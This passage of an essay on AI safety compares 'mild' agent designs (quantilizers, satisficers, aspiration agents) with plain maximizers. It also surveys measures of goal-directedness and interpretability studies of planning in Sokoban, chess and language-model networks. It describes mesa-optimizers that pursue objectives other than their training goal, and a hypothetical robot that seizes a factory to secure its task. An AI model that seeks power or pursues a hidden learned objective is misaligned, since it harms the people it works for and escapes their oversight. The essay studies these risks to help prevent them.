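Two of the designs aren't unconstrained expected utility maximizers. The KL penalty isn't linear in the agent's probabilities, so the KL agent's only optimal policy can be random, which can't happen when an agent maximizes expected utility without constraints. The quantilizer's objective is linear, but the caps exclude the distributions that would score highest. Before applying a theorem about expected utility maximizers to a quantilizer, a critic who has shown that it maximizes E[U] under a constraint has to check that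 the proof still works with that constraint.

An agent can also fit one of these formulas without calculating it. An old objection to treating limited agents as optimizers is that finding the best plan while accounting for one's own limits is harder than finding the best plan alone. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent doesn't have to reason about its limits. It can search at random until its resources run out, and an observer can describe its choices with a probability distribution.

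### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with a few bits of choice?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is for all practical purposes a perfect maximizer that must specify its plan in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. On this view, quantilizing is just another way of restricting an AI's output, an approach safety researchers had already examined and found unsatisfactory.

Suppose we draw plans from γ one after another and number them. About one in ten belongs to the best tenth, so one of these nearly always turns up within a few dozen draws, and its number takes only a few bits to write. A maximizer that can send only short numbers therefore does about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, suppose γ favors plans with short descriptions. Then the best plan describable in n bits has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c, and a quantilizer with q set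 to that value does at least as well as the maximizer that picks this plan.

The comparison has some merit. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that one can view KL divergence as the amount of information an agent has to send to the part of it that acts. The quantilizer in the table diverges from γ by about 2.4 bits, and the caps keep any quantilizer with q = 0.1 from diverging by more than 3.3 bits.

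But the effect of a limit on bits depends on what the bits stand for. If the robot has a numbered list of its five plans, three bits are enough to name any of them, and a maximizer names E. If common plans instead have short names and rare plans have long ones, a plan with base probability γ takes about log₂(1/γ) bits. C then takes 3 bits, D 7 and E 14, so the best plan a maximizer can name in three bits is C. A maximizer that picks the best of ten random draws from γ also uses about 3.3 bits, and it chooses E about once in 1,000 runs, just as the quantilizer does. In the last two cases, the link between the bits and γ protects the factory, and the critic's summary leaves out that link.

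Theorists often ignore constants like c, but c matters too because each extra bit it adds halves q. Ten extra bits would reduce q from 0.1 to slightly less than 0.0001, and a quantilizer with that setting chooses E every time. The equivalence also covers only the two agents' scores on U, so they may choose different plans and do different amounts of harm.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

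Jobst Heitzig and collaborators have tried to design AI agents without a utility function. Their working hypothesis is that a very capable AI must never maximize any function of the state or history of the world. They instead give the agent an *aspiration*, which in the simplest version is a target for the expected total of some quantity. Unlike a satisficer, which may exceed its threshold, this agent must match its target exactly.

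At each step, the agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could still reach. It picks one action suited to a total at or below the target and one suited to a total at or above it, then randomizes between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It observes the result, sets a matching target for the new situation and repeats the procedure. Heitzig and collaborators prove that the expected total equals the original target if that target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

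Suppose our robot aspires to a success probability of 0.95. It can reach that probability by choosing B 44% of the time and C 56%, or by choosing A about 10% of the time and seizing the factory the other 90%. Heitzig and collaborators give a similar example. An agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its preindustrial level could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

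So hitting a target isn't enough for safety, and they don't say it is. They like targets because a great many policies meet them, while usually only one or a few policies maximize a function. The designer can then choose among the policies that meet the target by other criteria, such as how much the agent changes its environment or how much power it gains.

A critic can still rewrite this agent as a maximizer of −(E[U] − 0.95)², an objective that is short, fixed in advance and open to refutation. But this is again a function of the agent's probabilities and can't be written as the expected utility of outcomes, since no such utility would make all these mixtures optimal while ruling out C alone. The rewriting doesn't contradict the working hypothesis either, because Heitzig and collaborators avoid only one kind of objective and allow the agent to optimize functions of its own policy, such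 as how random it is.

The selection criteria may also bring back some of the old problem. If the robot picks whichever pair of plans requires the least effort, it minimizes effort as hard as it can, and a flaw in how effort is measured matters as much as it did for the penalty agent. A commenter objected that the danger lies more in conflicting goals than in maximization, since an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still fight people who would switch it off. Heitzig's side agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and described aspirations as a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete plan.

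### What the objective rewards at the margin

Each of these agents maximizes something, so it is more informative to ask what each would give up for a little more success. Moving from D to E raises the chance of a pink car by 0.000999 and takes 995 more units of effort. The plain maximizer makes the move however much effort it takes. The penalty agent would accept at most a tenth of a unit of extra effort. The satisficer gains nothing from the move but has no reason to avoid it, and the agent with a target of 0.95 would have to offset the extra success by failing more often elsewhere. For the KL agent, each doubling of E's probability relative to γ lowers the adjusted reward by another 0.07. The quantilizer prefers E as strongly as the maximizer does, but can't choose it with probability above 0.001.

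A wrong input can change these answers. Suppose a bug gives E a score of 2. The KL agent now chooses E 86% of the time, because exp(βU) grows exponentially with the score. The quantilizer still chooses E once in 1,000 runs, because it uses the scores only to rank the plans and E was already at the top. The penalty agent still chooses C, and would until E's score reached about 11.

An error in γ has a different effect. If γ comes from faulty records in which human painters seize the factory on one job in ten, the quantilizer chooses E every time and the KL agent chooses it about 23% of the time. The penalty agent still chooses C because it doesn't use γ, but it is the one that fails if the robot can hide its effort. A critic judging a particular design should therefore find out which of these inputs is most likely to be wrong, and how large the error must be to make the extreme plan worth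 choosing.

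## Measuring how well a goal predicts the behavior

A critic who has written down what a mild agent supposedly maximizes still has to show that this goal explains the behavior better than chance or a plain mechanism would. The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thinks we may ascribe a goal to the thing to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. Several research groups have developed numerical measures of how much it helps.

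### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system. As a *device*, the system follows a rule that maps what it has seen and done to what it does next. As an *agent*, it has a goal and mostly picks actions that serve that goal. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path more easily than a goal of reaching the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead, is easier to explain as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is shorter than the long list of arbitrary-looking numbers that describes its mechanism.

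To make the comparison exact, they give the two kinds of explanation equal probability in advance and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

A is the average probability of the observed actions under the goal-based explanations, and D is their average probability under the mechanical ones. Each goal-based explanation allows for mistakes by assuming that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. A also averages over all values of ε.

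One test used a triangle that moves around a grid with four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives −ln D and −ln A for five paths. Because these are negative logarithms, a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
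| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path's difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The random path fits neither explanation well, but the device is more likely, with a probability of 0.92. For the path that changes direction, the figure of 30.3 assumes that agents sometimes switch goals. Without that assumption, it rises to 92.1 and the device becomes the more likely explanation, so the result depends on which goals the observer allows.

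The third path is the most relevant to mild agents. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, and the test still favored an agent by almost 100,000 to 1. The test showed that the triangle was heading for the balloon, but it didn't measure how hard the triangle was trying to get there.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a mechanism. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It requires a model of how an agent with utility function U would behave, and if the model were a perfect maximizer, a single mistake would refute it. So for every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. For a single choice,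 the resulting policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σ_b exp(β E[U | b, s]),

where s is what the agent observes and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain, and a negative β favors bad actions. This is the KL agent's formula with a base distribution that treats all options equally.

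The score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ_t (ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t))],

where the average is over what π actually does and n_t is the number of actions available at step t. It measures, in nats, how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than a uniformly random guess does.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model then goes toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The score is

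0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, while a mouse that picks each action with equal probability scores 0.

In longer tasks, the value of an action also depends on what the agent will do later. One computes it backward from the last step:

Q_t(s, a) = E[U_t + (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, b))],

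where s′ is the next state. This is ordinary planning, except that a smoothed maximum replaces the assumption that the agent will choose perfectly from then on. The model policy is the earlier formula with Q in place of expected utility. To find the best β, one uses the fact that the slope of the predictive score as β changes is

E[U | π] − E[U | π_β].

β should go up if the agent gets more utility than the model, and down if it gets less. The score has a single peak in β, so this procedure finds it.

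If the utility function is unknown, we can represent it with a neural network and adjust the network and β together to best predict the behavior. This search can get stuck before it finds the best fit, so its result is only a lower bound. Whether or not the utility function is known, the method requires running different policies in the agent's environment, so recordings of the agent's behavior aren't enough.

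MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U with aU + b leaves the score unchanged for any a other than 0. Since a can be negative, an agent that avoids a goal scores the same as one that pursues it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, with β = −ln 2. They note that one can mark avoidance by putting a minus sign on the score when the agent does worse than chance.

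They also prove that an agent scores 0 for any utility function it can't influence, so a stone scores 0 for wanting cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* replies that 0 is also the highest possible score in such cases, so all behaviors tie. That seems right, so an agent may score 0 either because it can't affect the outcome or because it isn't pursuing it.

Another theorem is that if an agent can affect a distant result only through some nearer variables, it scores at least as high for the nearer variables as for the distant result, provided that any utility function over each is allowed. Someone who suspects that a factory robot is planning for next year can therefore look for evidence in how it affects the state of the factory tomorrow. But the score can't show whether the robot wants that state for its own sake or as a means to a later result.

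### Noisier policies and easier tasks

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent has to get from one top corner to the other while wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. Its reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

The first experiment used policies that made random moves with probability ε. The score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.2 at ε = 0.5, and less than 0.01 from ε = 0.7 on. With a fitted utility function, the scores at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.1.

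The difference between 2.4 and 26.1 is striking because these policies pursued the environment's reward whenever they weren't moving at random. A likely explanation is that the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas these agents were just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a wrong assumption about mistakes can make an agent's actual goal look like a poor explanation of its behavior.

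In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal grew from one square to four. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, with a slight rise at the last step. They fell overall because more policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it. All four policies were perfect maximizers, so a low score doesn't show that an agent is mild. A designer who gives a maximizer a small, easily achieved goal may lower its score without making it optimize any less hard.

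The fitted utility function scored between 32 and 35 throughout. The optimal policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal containing only those squares predicted their behavior better than the real goal did.

### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask the critic to name a goal. They generate policies in three ways: by choosing actions at random, by drawing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and by doing the same with a *sparse* reward function, which is close to zero almost everywhere. Sparsity stands in for simplicity, since a sparse function takes less work to specify. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

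G(π) = P(π | drawn by the more goal-directed method) / P(π | drawn by the less goal-directed method).

Nobody can list all the reward functions, so researchers train a classifier to guess which of two methods produced a policy. If the methods are equally common and the classifier gives probability p to the more goal-directed one, the policy's score is G = p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 gets a score of 4.

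They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and passed through states with more ways out, much like the optimal policies that Turner and colleagues studied. By this standard, a robot that paints its car and then rests looks somewhat less goal-directed than one that keeps moving, even though a maximizer also rests once it has reached its highest-utility state.

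Xu and Rivera also trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small open language model, on math problems. Some copies learned from every token of the answers and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier given the models' activations could rank models trained on a different set of math problems by how sparse their training signal had been. This shows that the type of training leaves a trace in the activations, but not that the sparsely trained models pursued goals more, which was the assumption behind the test.

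### Scores for language models

The tests so far confuse skill with effort, because an agent that fails to reach a goal may be trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

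Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model could reach 16.8 cm by using its abilities fully, and its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each step of a task separately. For example, they asked a model to work out the height of one block from unlimited measurements, each with a typical error of 10%. They then used the size of the model's errors to simulate how well it would build towers. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on each task with three, four and five blocks, 30 times for each number of blocks.

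Most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but then started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

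Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, with optimal play on fully visible grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% to 66.6% as more walls were added. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the grid included a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

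On a bigger grid, the model may have a less precise idea of where things are, and it would be odd to conclude instead that it wants to reach the goal less. So Arghal and colleagues also examine its internal representations. Levine argues more generally that the same behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. For example, a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic may have a map that labels the highway as the customer's address.

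A low score can also come from the observer's choice of utility functions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, fitted values to the same model's moves on a grid with a locked door and a key. The values predicted 29.2% of new moves when the model had to answer at once and 45.2% when it could reason first. Guessing among the four moves would give 25%. Yet Arghal and colleagues found that 98.7% of the model's moves on similar grids were optimal for reaching the goal. The results of the two studies aren't strictly comparable, since several moves can be optimal at once, but the model was probably more goal-directed than the fitted values suggested.

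### Mild agents and clumsy maximizers

MEG is a poor test of mildness because it allows for any degree of competence. The slope of the score with respect to β depends on the agent's policy only through its average utility, and the score at β = 0 is always 0. So for a known utility function in a given environment, two agents with the same average utility get the same score, whatever else they do.

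The robot with five plans for getting a pink car shows how much this hides. The table below treats its choice of plan as a single decision. The third column uses the chance of a pink car as the utility, and the fourth allows any utility function over the five plans.

| Policy | Average chance of success | MEG for a pink car | MEG for any utility over plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always seize the factory | 0.999999 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
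| Always apply a careful coat | 0.99 | 0.34 | 1.61 |
| Seize the factory 98% of the time, otherwise leave the job to the forgetful colleague | 0.99 | 0.34 | 1.51 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| Pick a plan at random | 0.878 | 0 | 0 |

The careful painter and the clumsy maximizer both score 0.34, although one of them nearly always seizes the factory. The quantilizer seizes it once in 1,000 runs and scores slightly higher than both.

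The fourth column uses the trivial representation again, which makes the careful painter look as goal-directed as the robot that always seizes the factory. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. To address it, they restrict utility to variables, such as states, that exclude the agent's actions. But the score can be misleadingly low if a critic leaves out the variable the agent cares about.

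The result also depends on what counts as chance. The human painter from the same example averages 0.80, which is worse than picking one of the five plans at random. MEG therefore fits a negative β, as though people slightly preferred not to have pink cars, and gives the painter a score of 0.07.

Everitt and colleagues' measure comes closer to detecting mildness, because it can distinguish an agent that holds back from one that lacks skill. But if all five plans are within the robot's abilities, careful coats score 0.92, the plan with spare equipment and repeated checks scores 0.99, and seizing the factory scores 1. The last two scores differ by only 0.01, though the difference between the plans matters enormously to the factory's owner. A consistently mild agent could also be mistaken for a fully goal-directed one. If a model measures every block just once, even when measuring is the whole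 task, anyone relying on the test will underestimate its abilities and conclude that it uses them fully. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its examples is the difference between wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin. Disputes over mild agents often involve a similar distinction, since "get the car painted" and "make a painted car as certain as possible" usually lead to the same actions. The scores depend on the observer's choices, so here too a critic should make those choices before watching the agent.

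It helps to compare specific models of the agent, as Orseau and colleagues do, instead of relying on a single score. The noisy maximizer that best fits the careful painter chooses the careful coat only 28% of the time and seizes the factory about a third of the time. A satisficer that checks plans in order of effort chooses the careful coat every time. Ten careful coats in ten jobs are therefore more than 300,000 times as likely under the satisficer as under the noisy maximizer. But a maximizer with a small penalty for effort also chooses the careful coat every time, so the same evidence doesn't favor the satisficer over it. A thousand more jobs wouldn't distinguish those two as long as the plans and the effort they require stayed the same.

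## Looking for goals and search inside the agent

The satisficer and the effort-penalized maximizer choose the same plan on every job, but their programs differ. The satisficer stops at the first plan that meets its threshold, while the maximizer scores every plan and picks the one with the highest score. Anyone who can read the programs can tell them apart without watching either agent work.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it represents internally. They wanted this definition because machine learning can involve optimization at two levels. The learning algorithm searches for network settings that earn high scores in training. The resulting network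 may apply fixed rules, or it may run its own search, in which case they call it a *mesa-optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may end up searching for red things.

Under this definition, the indicator function no longer makes everything a maximizer. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick behaves as if it optimized the objective of acting like a brick, but a brick doesn't represent that objective or search for ways to achieve it. Shah expects, but does not prove, that an agent maximizing an explicitly represented utility function will be goal-directed most of the time. Shah's reason is that such a function must be fairly simple to fit inside the agent, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goals. Hubinger and colleagues say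 it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe goals they worry about.

### Bottle caps and livers

Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* argues that results alone can't identify an optimizer. Suppose a system counts as optimizing an objective if the objective scores much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A lid on a bottle of water would then qualify, because water stays in the bottle far more reliably with the lid on. But the lid is only a rigid object, and the person who designed it did the optimizing.

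Filan adds a more complicated example, the liver, to answer the objection that a lid is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Without a working liver, Filan would die and stop earning money, and it's hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make Filan much richer. By the results-based definition, the liver therefore optimizes Filan's bank balance, though it seems more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

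The definition can also miss real optimizers, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The counterexamples are based on thought experiments in which a person acts freely but the same thing would have happened anyway. Suppose a robot searches for a good way to paint a car pink, and a second robot stands ready to paint it if the first one doesn't. The car ends up pink with or without the first robot, so if we judge the first robot only by its results, it optimizes nothing.

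Filan wants a definition of an optimizer that people can check by reading a program, partly so that they can avoid running dangerous ones. In a later review of the essay, Filan didn't know of any definition that achieved this. One reader argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand the mechanism, much as bubbles in boiling water look alive until one knows the physics. Filan replied that a program that runs UCB, a standard rule for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, still looks like an optimization algorithm even to someone who fully understands it. That seems right for a program that people wrote, but nobody has labeled the parts of a trained network.

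### Three questions about the search

An agent can search for high-scoring plans without searching very hard, so the definition doesn't separate mild agents from maximizers. To do that, one can ask three more questions about the search. Is there a step that ranks the options and takes the top one? What stops the search? Does the agent also optimize the stopping rule? For the designs in the pink car example, the answers might be these:

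| Design | Takes the top-ranked option? | What stops the search? | Optimizes the stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizer | Yes | It has scored every plan | No |
| Satisficer that checks plans in order of effort | No | A plan reaches 0.95 | No |
| Quantilizer that sorts 1,000 draws and picks one of the best 100 at random | No | It has made 1,000 draws | No |
| Agent that pays for thinking time | Yes, among the plans it has found | More thinking would cost more than it gains | Yes |

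Ranking plans doesn't by itself make an agent a maximizer. A quantilizer sorts its plans by score, as a maximizer might, but then picks one at random from the top fraction instead of taking the highest-scoring plan.

The third question matters because an agent that optimizes its stopping rule may stop being mild when searching gets easier. At the original ticket price, the slot-machine player was indistinguishable from a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95. If tickets become a hundred times cheaper, the player holds out for 0.995 and buys 200 tickets on average, while the satisficer still stops at 0.95. An observer couldn't have predicted this from their play at the original price, but could have from their programs, because the satisficer's contains a fixed threshold and the player's compares the price of a ticket with the expected gain.

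### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Answering these questions for a trained network takes experiments. The most detailed answers concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in planning routine or model of the game. The paper counts the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

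First the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The probes could predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

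Next they edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never take. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. When they edited the route of a box instead, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34%, so the plans affect what the player does.

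Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design and found where it stores its plans. They call certain groups of activations path channels, each of which represents one direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box or the player will move in that direction from there. Erasing the contents of 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%.

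This account comes close to answering the first two questions. The network extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and obstacles send negative values back along a path until it disappears. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins, which is roughly equivalent to taking the maximum. Signals from walls and targets stop a path from growing further.

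But the competing values don't measure how good a finished path is. The network lost 0.1 points of reward per step in training, so a maximizer of that reward would prefer short paths. The network usually takes short paths, but only because they tend to connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two paths. They call it a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. It also looks somewhat like the satisficer that checks plans in order of effort, since the first complete path tends to win.

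The third question is still open. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a finding from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that the network often pauses before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. Pausing reduces reward, so the network may be weighing the benefit of more thought against the lost reward. Alternatively, it may have learned a habit of pausing in positions that look difficult. All of this evidence comes from small networks and mostly from a single game, and Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

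### A chess network that finds the win and plays something else

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version didn't.

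The network stores information separately for each square of the board, so researchers could replace the information for one square with what the network would have stored for a slightly different position. The square where the player's move after next would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the squares with no special role, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the player's move after next 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

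Searching involves comparing lines of moves, while a player can look ahead along just one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network analyzes several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the network's computation into simpler parts and also reported parallel reasoning about moves.

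The network often doesn't rank these lines and play the best one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation ended at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the network's final choice was a different move. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the winning move higher.

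Most of the winning moves began sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they changed the activations to make the network less responsive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. The training objective didn't require this caution, since in these positions it would have put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move. The preference probably helps in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it's wrong.

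So a network can look ahead, evaluate the results correctly and still not take the option it rates highest. Before answering yes to the first question, a critic has to show that the ranking determines the output. The chess network also shouldn't reassure a designer who wants a mild agent. The network sometimes passes up a checkmate two moves away, so its caution isn't a stopping rule, and a fairly simple change to the activations removes much of that caution.

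### A goal and a map in a language model

Arghal and colleagues used a probe to read their language model's map of the grid from its activations, to find out whether its wrong turns came from a weak goal or a poor map. The probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but on average it placed the player and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe reached 39% accuracy, compared with 76% for the main one, so the information isn't stored in an easily readable form.

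They then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many errors come from a blurry map rather than a weak goal. This is plausible, but the second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would match the map by chance. There are only four moves, and two are often equally good. Slightly more of the model's moves, about 87%, were also optimal on the real grid than on the decoded map.

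Decoders could also recover parts of a plan. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in text and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Larger decoders weren't consistently better, which suggests that the decoder was reading a plan rather than solving the maze itself.

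The evidence that the model uses what the probes found is much weaker than in the Sokoban network. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the player or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. They regard the causal link as unresolved. They also did not identify a step that compares plans or a rule that ends the comparison, so the three questions remain unanswered for this model.

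### Extreme behavior without search

Suppose engineers run the plain maximizer on every job a robot could face, record its choices in a table, and build a second robot that looks up its actions there. The two robots behave identically, and both seize the paint factory. But the second robot doesn't search, and by Hubinger and colleagues' definition a model that learns a separate output for every input is never a mesa-optimizer. If we call every agent without internal search mild, we have to call this robot mild even though it seizes the factory.

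If a job isn't in the table, the first robot can work out a new way to get into the factory, and the second can't. That is a good reason to fear the first robot more, but the second can still get into the factories its table covers. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as following rules that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything, yet a floating weed can still cover a lake. A negative result from the structural test therefore rules out only one source of extreme behavior, and the designer still has to check the effects of the agent's habits.

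### Maximizing parts in a mild agent

An agent's outermost program may be clearly mild even if one of its parts isn't. Suppose a quantilizer draws its plans from a network trained to imitate human painters. If the network searches for plans that make a pink car as certain as possible, most of its suggestions may involve the factory, and drawing at random from the best of them doesn't help. A mild program can also call a maximizer as a tool, or build one.

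Nobody has to put such a part there on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why varied tasks might favor it. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and has to spread them over N tasks that each need a different policy. It can instead spend f(x) of these bits on making the network able to search, which then supplies x bits on whatever task it faces. Each task receives

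(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With ten tasks, the best x is 5, and search supplies about 0.5% of the total. With 100 tasks, the best x is 50, and search supplies 40%. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Still, it gives a designer some reason to look harder for hidden search in a robot that does every kind of job than in one that only paints cars.

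Leela has the opposite arrangement. The network alone tends to pick safe moves, but the full engine uses it only to guide a search program, and with enough search the engine finds wins that the network passed up. A designer who tested the network and found it cautious would be wrong to expect the same of the engine. The three questions therefore apply to the whole system, including any program that calls the network many times and keeps the best result.

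### When the objective isn't stored in one place

The Sokoban network's preference about path length comes from how quickly paths grow and connect. Its path channels don't store a measure of length, so someone who searched them for one could wrongly conclude that length doesn't affect the network's choice of path. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain the preference only after working out much of the planning process. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' study is far larger, and edits to single layers failed, which suggests that whatever guides its moves is spread across many layers.

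This also makes the definition harder to apply. An "explicitly represented" objective is easy to recognize if it's a line of code, but if it exists only as a pattern in how thousands of activations influence one another, careful researchers could disagree about whether the network represents it at all. A failed search for an objective is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, especially in a large network. Finding an objective, and showing that editing it changes the behavior as expected, is much stronger evidence that it exists.

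### Warnings before the behavior changes

Looking inside an agent is most useful when a dangerous agent and a harmless one still behave alike. In mazes where every door is red, watching a network can't show whether it is seeking doors or red things. A researcher who can edit the network's representation of color may be able to find out before the network encounters a blue door.

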